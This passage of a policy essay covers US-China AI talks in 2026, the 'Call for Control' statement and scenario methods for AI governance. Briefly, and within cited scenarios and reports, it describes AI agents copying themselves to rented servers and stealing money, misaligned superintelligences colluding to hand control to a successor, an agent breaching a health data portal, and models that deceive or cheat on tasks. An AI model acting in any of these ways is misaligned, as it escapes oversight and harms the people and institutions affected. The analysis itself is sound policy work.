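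### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry announced it (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the discussion, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Both men mainly handle economic matters. They can trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or chip sales, but they would need help from technical and military officials to deal with an AI system that had escaped control.

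Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shows that the two governments' accounts are nearly the same, apart from the name they use for the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to say "SI", while China's foreign ministry still wrote "AI". More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what it would tell the other.

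On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides, in the next stage, to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Such an exchange would not require either country to adopt the other's methods.

The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but apparently not as a session of the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month, and UDN gives the date as 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place or produced anything, so the dialogue's known results are the incident channel and a plan to exchange testing practices.

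### What the incident channel still needs

The channel will be of little use until both governments can find out about incidents in their own countries. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, says each would first have to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and assign technical staff to the work.

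Experts disagree about where the threshold should be. Triolo expects that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese portal without causing damage, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's trigger but perhaps not under Chan's stricter one. If Washington didn't report it, China might discover the intrusion on its own and mistake it for espionage.

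A warning also has to be credible. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, so the recipient would still want logs or other evidence. Those logs might reveal how the model worked or how its owner monitored it. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

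Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that if AI affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, the message should go straight to both countries' leaders. She distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is better suited to accidents, since a government has little reason to announce its own attack.

### An unwritten rule for armies

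On 20 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement. China's foreign ministry referred to human control of AI in general but not to limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes.

Bessent described the understanding in different ways. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a person. The first version would seem to require a person to approve every strike, while the last would allow a general to approve an attack by 500 drones that then chose their own targets.

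TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it. Both have military reasons to interpret it loosely. In September, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the Chinese army wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its opponents.

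In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi set a narrower precedent by agreeing that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise is just as hard to verify but much clearer, because everyone knows what a nuclear launch is. The new understanding covers far more situations, and the two governments would have to define "major operation" before either could accuse the other of a breach.

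### The Call for Control

Most of the pressure for stronger arrangements comes from middle powers. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

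The proposed institution resembles Belfield's AI agency more than MIRI's worldwide ban. The Call contains no limit on training, no penalty for breaking a rule and no joint project. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres, or only helping national regulators with their own checks. A meeting called after a model crosses a threshold might also come too late during an intelligence explosion. Still, the Call includes verification, which goes further than anything the United States and China have announced together.

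The signatories represent the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list published that day did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea or India, although other leaders could still endorse the statement. Of the nine countries that MacAskill proposes as founders of "Intelsat for AGI", only Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands had signed.

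These governments gave up little by signing, because most of the companies that the new rules would restrict are American or Chinese, and the leaders promised only to support further work. Asking for inspections of other countries' laboratories is easier than accepting them at home. Their support would be more convincing if they offered to pay for the institution or opened their own data centres to a trial.

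The Call also asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms. The UN already has an independent scientific panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025 to assess the evidence about AI's opportunities and risks. The panel can help governments agree on the facts, but it has no power to set rules or inspect anyone.

### What the developers offer

Some developers have called for more restraint than their governments have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

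Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). VOA reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, later published his own warning, saying he found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

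Admitting evaluators is the easiest part of Amodei's plan, because a company can do it without falling behind. Coordinating the pace is harder, because each company would need to trust that the others had slowed down. Competition law may also forbid companies to agree on a pace privately, so they would probably need a government's permission. American companies would also want to know what China was doing.

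The table below places the main acts on the scale. None of them reaches joint development.

| Act | Step on the scale | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Talk | Met in September 2026 |
| US-China incident channel | Notification | Both governments announced it, but have not defined an incident |
| US-China exchange of testing practices | Talk that could lead to common standards | Bessent expected it |
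| US-China understanding on military decisions | Common standard | Bessent reported it, and no written statement contains it |
| US-China "joint guardrails" | Probably common standards | Trump announced them without details |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Talk, and perhaps common standards | China proposed it |
| White House accord | Common standards within the United States | Six companies signed it, but it is voluntary |
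| Evaluators inside companies | Inspection, but by private evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI promised it |
| Call for Control | Common standards and perhaps inspection | 22 leaders signed a request |

### Why the two powers stay near the bottom

Rivals can agree to warn each other about accidents while they continue to compete, because the warnings do not affect who wins. Bessent said that human control of military operations likewise had "nothing to do with competition". Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

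Any limit on AI development would affect the competition between the United States and China. If both countries stopped today, China would have to accept second place for as long as the halt lasted. If the limit allowed China to catch up before it took effect, the United States would lose the advantage it has tried to protect with chip controls. Inspection has a similar problem, because the side with more valuable secrets has more to lose.

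Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. If both are right, a narrower lead could make Trump less willing to talk without making China readier to accept limits. Chan considers a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

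### What could move them

An accident might make governments more willing to cooperate, or less. Trump announced the joint guardrails while he was under pressure over growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Liao expects AI mistakes to keep killing people until a catastrophic error makes everyone reconsider, and he wants governments to work out in advance how such errors could start or prolong a war. But if people blamed Chinese models for a disaster, Bessent's argument for staying ahead would become more popular.

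National laws could prepare the way for common standards. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could write these duties into its own law without letting foreign inspectors in. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the Chinese commentators that his state could go first if the federal government moved slowly. It could regulate the companies based there, but it could not commit the United States to a treaty.

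Congress has so far done little. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human responsibility and skills as the armed forces adopt AI, and neither had passed by late November. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She is only one member, but voters from both parties showed at the November elections that they oppose unlimited growth in data centres. They may object to noise or pollution and still want their country to lead in AI, so their opposition might slow construction without producing an agreement with China.

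Small successes might also build trust. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. McGuire sees the talks as a way to build confidence and help each government understand the risks. Building trust this way could take years and, like Russia's energy trade with Europe, might not change either government's aims.

The signatories of the Call could try to speed things up. The Netherlands has the most leverage over the chip supply. If Washington agreed, it could give countries that accepted inspection better access to its chip-making machines. The other signatories lack similar leverage and can mostly offer money, expertise and a place to meet.

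Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A published definition of an AI incident and a deadline for reporting such incidents would be a firmer commitment than another statement about human control.

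## How can a government choose before it knows which future is coming?

Governments have to choose an AI policy without knowing how fast AI will improve or who will control it, and experts are too divided to tell them. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 362 people, mostly with a background in foreign policy or AI. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens. Few chose an answer near the middle. Of those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over.

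Governments have often planned badly for events they could partly foresee. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* gives the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as examples. American officials could see many of the forces behind both events, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest cases.

### Eight possible worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) suggest planning for several futures at once. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether superintelligence is within reach, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

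| World | Superintelligence within reach? | Copying | Is China racing? | Main advice to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls and explore mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead, slow down if safety requires it and earn other countries' trust |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Build defences and work with China to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states |
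| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Invest steadily in research and spread American systems abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems quickly, perhaps by publishing safe versions |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Compete to have other countries adopt American systems |

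Officials would first test each policy against the world they think most likely. They would then check how it performs in the most dangerous worlds, and whether they could reverse it if they turned out to be wrong. A Manhattan Project might make sense in World 1, but in World 3 rivals would soon copy whatever it built, so putting all the work in one project would add little security.

The essay defines success largely as keeping an American advantage, and none of its eight worlds includes a joint project. None of its questions covers how hard alignment is, either. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding a question if superintelligence comes within reach, about whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. That may be too late, because a government deciding whether to race in World 1 already needs the answer.

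Policy can also move a country from one world to another, for example when export controls make copying harder. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn World 2 into World 1.

### Five scenarios with ten endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European research organisation. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings.

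In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Three of them show how a policy or a distribution of power can have unexpected results:

- In Plateau, progress slows and cheap local models spread. In one ending, somebody removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and a wave of cyberattacks follows. Nobody can recall the model.
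- In Diplomacy, an AI agent copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, which alarms governments into cooperating. The United States and China later agree to restrict the release of more capable models, but not their development. In one ending, safety researchers outside the United States can no longer study the best models, and alignment research falls behind.
- In Take-off, American and Chinese companies both release superintelligent systems. In one ending, these systems turn out to be misaligned in different ways. They negotiate, build a single successor that combines their aims, and let it take over.

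The last ending is a warning against relying on several AI systems to restrain one another, because the systems could turn a multipolar world into a unipolar one by agreeing with each other. But the ending is fiction, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

Özcan and colleagues also selected which scenarios to include. They began with nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers, and discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale harm, because policymakers had more to learn from the harmful case. So a policy that works in four of the five scenarios does not necessarily have an 80% chance of working.

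The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures without giving their likelihoods. It leaves out any British policy response so that officials can add their own and see what would change.

### An invented example

A government can also put rough numbers on its judgements. Suppose that it values its own victory in a race at 1, a rival's victory at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0. It thinks a race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, it has a 70% chance of winning. Racing is then worth

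0.7 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.53.

The government could instead join its rival in a project that it thinks has a 15% chance of catastrophe. If it values shared control at 0.5, the project is worth 0.85 × 0.5, or 0.43, and racing is better. At 0.7, the project is worth 0.60 and is better than racing. The two options are equal at about 0.63.

All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two ministers could agree on every risk and still choose differently, because only one of them would be content to share power.

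Less obviously, fear of the rival strengthens the case for the joint project, because the race has a 21% chance of ending in a rival's victory, while the project, if it holds, has none. If the government valued a rival's victory at 0, racing would be worth only 0.49, and the joint project would be better as long as shared control was worth more than 0.58.

The project might collapse. If that led to the same race as before, the government would lose nothing by having tried, and the ranking would stay the same. But the government might have shared its technology or fallen behind in the meantime. Suppose the later race has a 40% chance of catastrophe and, if catastrophe is avoided, only a 50% chance of victory. That race is worth 0.36. The table shows how likely a collapse can be before racing from the start becomes the better choice.

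| Value of shared control | Value of the project if it holds | Chance of collapse at which racing becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | Racing is better even with no risk of collapse |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 58% |

Better information can be valuable too. Suppose the government values shared control at 0.6, so the project is worth 0.51, slightly less than the 0.53 it expects from racing. It then learns that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If alignment is easy, the risk of catastrophe is 10% in a race and 5% in the project. If it is hard, the risks are 50% and 25%. The average risks are the same as before, so a government that had to choose immediately would still race. If it could find out which case is true before choosing, it would race in the easy case and join the project in the hard one, which would raise the expected value to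 0.57. The gain disappears if the rival no longer wants a joint project by then.

### Measures that help in many futures

A government can take useful steps before it chooses a course. The table ranks some measures by how many futures they would help in.

| Measure | Where it helps | Effect on a country's lead | Does it close off other choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic checks on power | Almost everywhere, because a government or a company could misuse AI in any of these futures | Small, if decisions are quick | No |
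| Incident reporting | Almost everywhere | Small, although reports may reveal weaknesses | No |
| Protecting model weights | Most futures, but less where rivals can easily copy a model in other ways | Protects it, at some cost in speed | Not by itself, but extreme secrecy would make inspection harder |
| Verification tools | Wherever rivals might accept limits | Very small | No |
| Draft treaties kept ready | Wherever rivals might accept limits, especially after an accident | None until governments sign | No |
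| Merging companies into one project | Mainly where superintelligence is near and copying is hard | Uncertain | Yes, because competition is hard to restore |
| Stopping alone | Where continuing is very dangerous, and rivals are far behind or would also stop | Large if rivals continue | A short pause does not, but a long one could make it impossible to catch up |
| Publishing frontier model weights | Mainly where progress is slow and copying is easy | Gives much of it away | Yes, because nobody can recall them |

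Governments have to take some of the less demanding measures early. Checks on power are easier to pass before anybody holds the power they limit, and verification tools take years to build. In the Diplomacy scenario, the American and Chinese leaders consider stopping development, but the technology for checking compliance is not ready and each fears that the other would run a secret project.

Draft treaties could be useful after a serious AI accident, because a government that already had one could propose it while others were still alarmed. In Brandt and Segal's survey, more than 70% of respondents thought such an accident would make international rules more coherent, but more than 60% thought it would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. The same alarm that helped a treaty might also lead a great power to take over its AI companies.

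Selling chips is also hard to undo, because tighter controls, such as those of November, cannot bring back chips that a buyer already has. CFR warned that looser American export rules could add two to three years' growth to China's computing power in 2026 alone.

### Keeping the option to stop

A government that chooses to race can still prepare to change its mind. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains how an American government project could do this, drawing partly on interviews with experts. She takes no position on whether there should be such a project.

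Any member of the technical staff who saw an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague, who would be barred from interacting with the model in case it talked them out of stopping. The staff might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's auditors and risk team, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota factories, where any worker on the production line can stop it. A saboteur could abuse the rule to halt training, but would need senior support to keep it halted for long.

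Congress would also create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to block the project's next step. Before each of four stages, developers would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that it was safe to continue:

- starting the main training run
- starting the further training that adapts the model to particular tasks
- using the model inside the project
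- giving it access to more systems, data or computing power.

A supermajority of the board would have to agree. If the developers could not make the case, the project would stop, even if nobody had proved the model was dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects these rules to cause pauses.

She also wants a fixed limit on how much AI can speed up the project's research. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking it to keep up.

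The government would write detailed plans for five crises: a pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, stolen model weights and an attempted coup by people inside the project. If the project paused because of a danger that would take a long time to fix, the United States would tell China, ideally with evidence it could verify, and seek a non-proliferation treaty. Sharing the evidence might be risky, because proof that a model can do something dangerous may also help a rival build a similar model.

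A national laboratory would develop verification tools outside the secret project to make an agreement possible. Its staff would need lower security clearances and could work with other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they jointly tested ways to measure nuclear explosions.

These rules would be weakest when they were most needed, because fear of a rival could influence how much risk the board tolerates, as Hastings-Woodhouse accepts. A president who appointed the board's members could also choose people who shared that fear.

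### Signs that would justify a change of course

A government can decide in advance what evidence would change its policy, which makes it harder to explain the evidence away later. The Centre for Future Generations gives numerical thresholds for several of its nine questions. The table combines some of these thresholds with signs suggested by Hastings-Woodhouse and by Sullivan and Feldman.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Reasonable change of course |
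|---|---|---|
| AI can make AI research at least three times faster | An intelligence explosion may be close | From voluntary standards to binding limits on the fastest work |
| One developer is at least a year ahead of all others | A single winner is more likely | The leader's government slows down for safety, and other governments seek a share of control |
| Rivals copy each breakthrough within weeks | A lasting lead is unlikely | From protecting a lead to building defences and agreeing on common rules |
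| Deception and cheating on tasks remain hard to prevent as models improve | Alignment is hard | From racing to a pause and negotiations |
| Methods for preventing such behaviour keep working on larger models | Alignment is easier | Looser limits, and less need for a joint monopoly |
| The United States and China each launch a project of more than $10 billion to gain a decisive advantage | An open race has begun | Urgent talks on restraint, with better protection in case they fail |
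| At least 20 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU accept binding limits | Rivals may be ready to stop racing | From parallel development to an inspection authority or a joint project |

The last of these has clearly not happened, because the Call for Control is not binding and neither the United States nor China signed it.

Governments can misread such signs. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, later analysis suggested that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends. She adds that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. She therefore wants the officials who track rivals to be separate from the people building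 AGI, who could use an alarming report to justify going faster.

A government can also misread a slowdown. In one ending of the Plateau scenario, most people think progress has stalled, and then one company's last huge training run succeeds. A government that had closed its AI safety institute during the lull would have to rebuild it in a hurry.

Governments should therefore ask for less evidence before taking steps they can reverse. One alarming test result could justify pausing a training run for a week. Merging a country's AI companies or publishing a frontier model's weights should require agreement among several independent sources of evidence.
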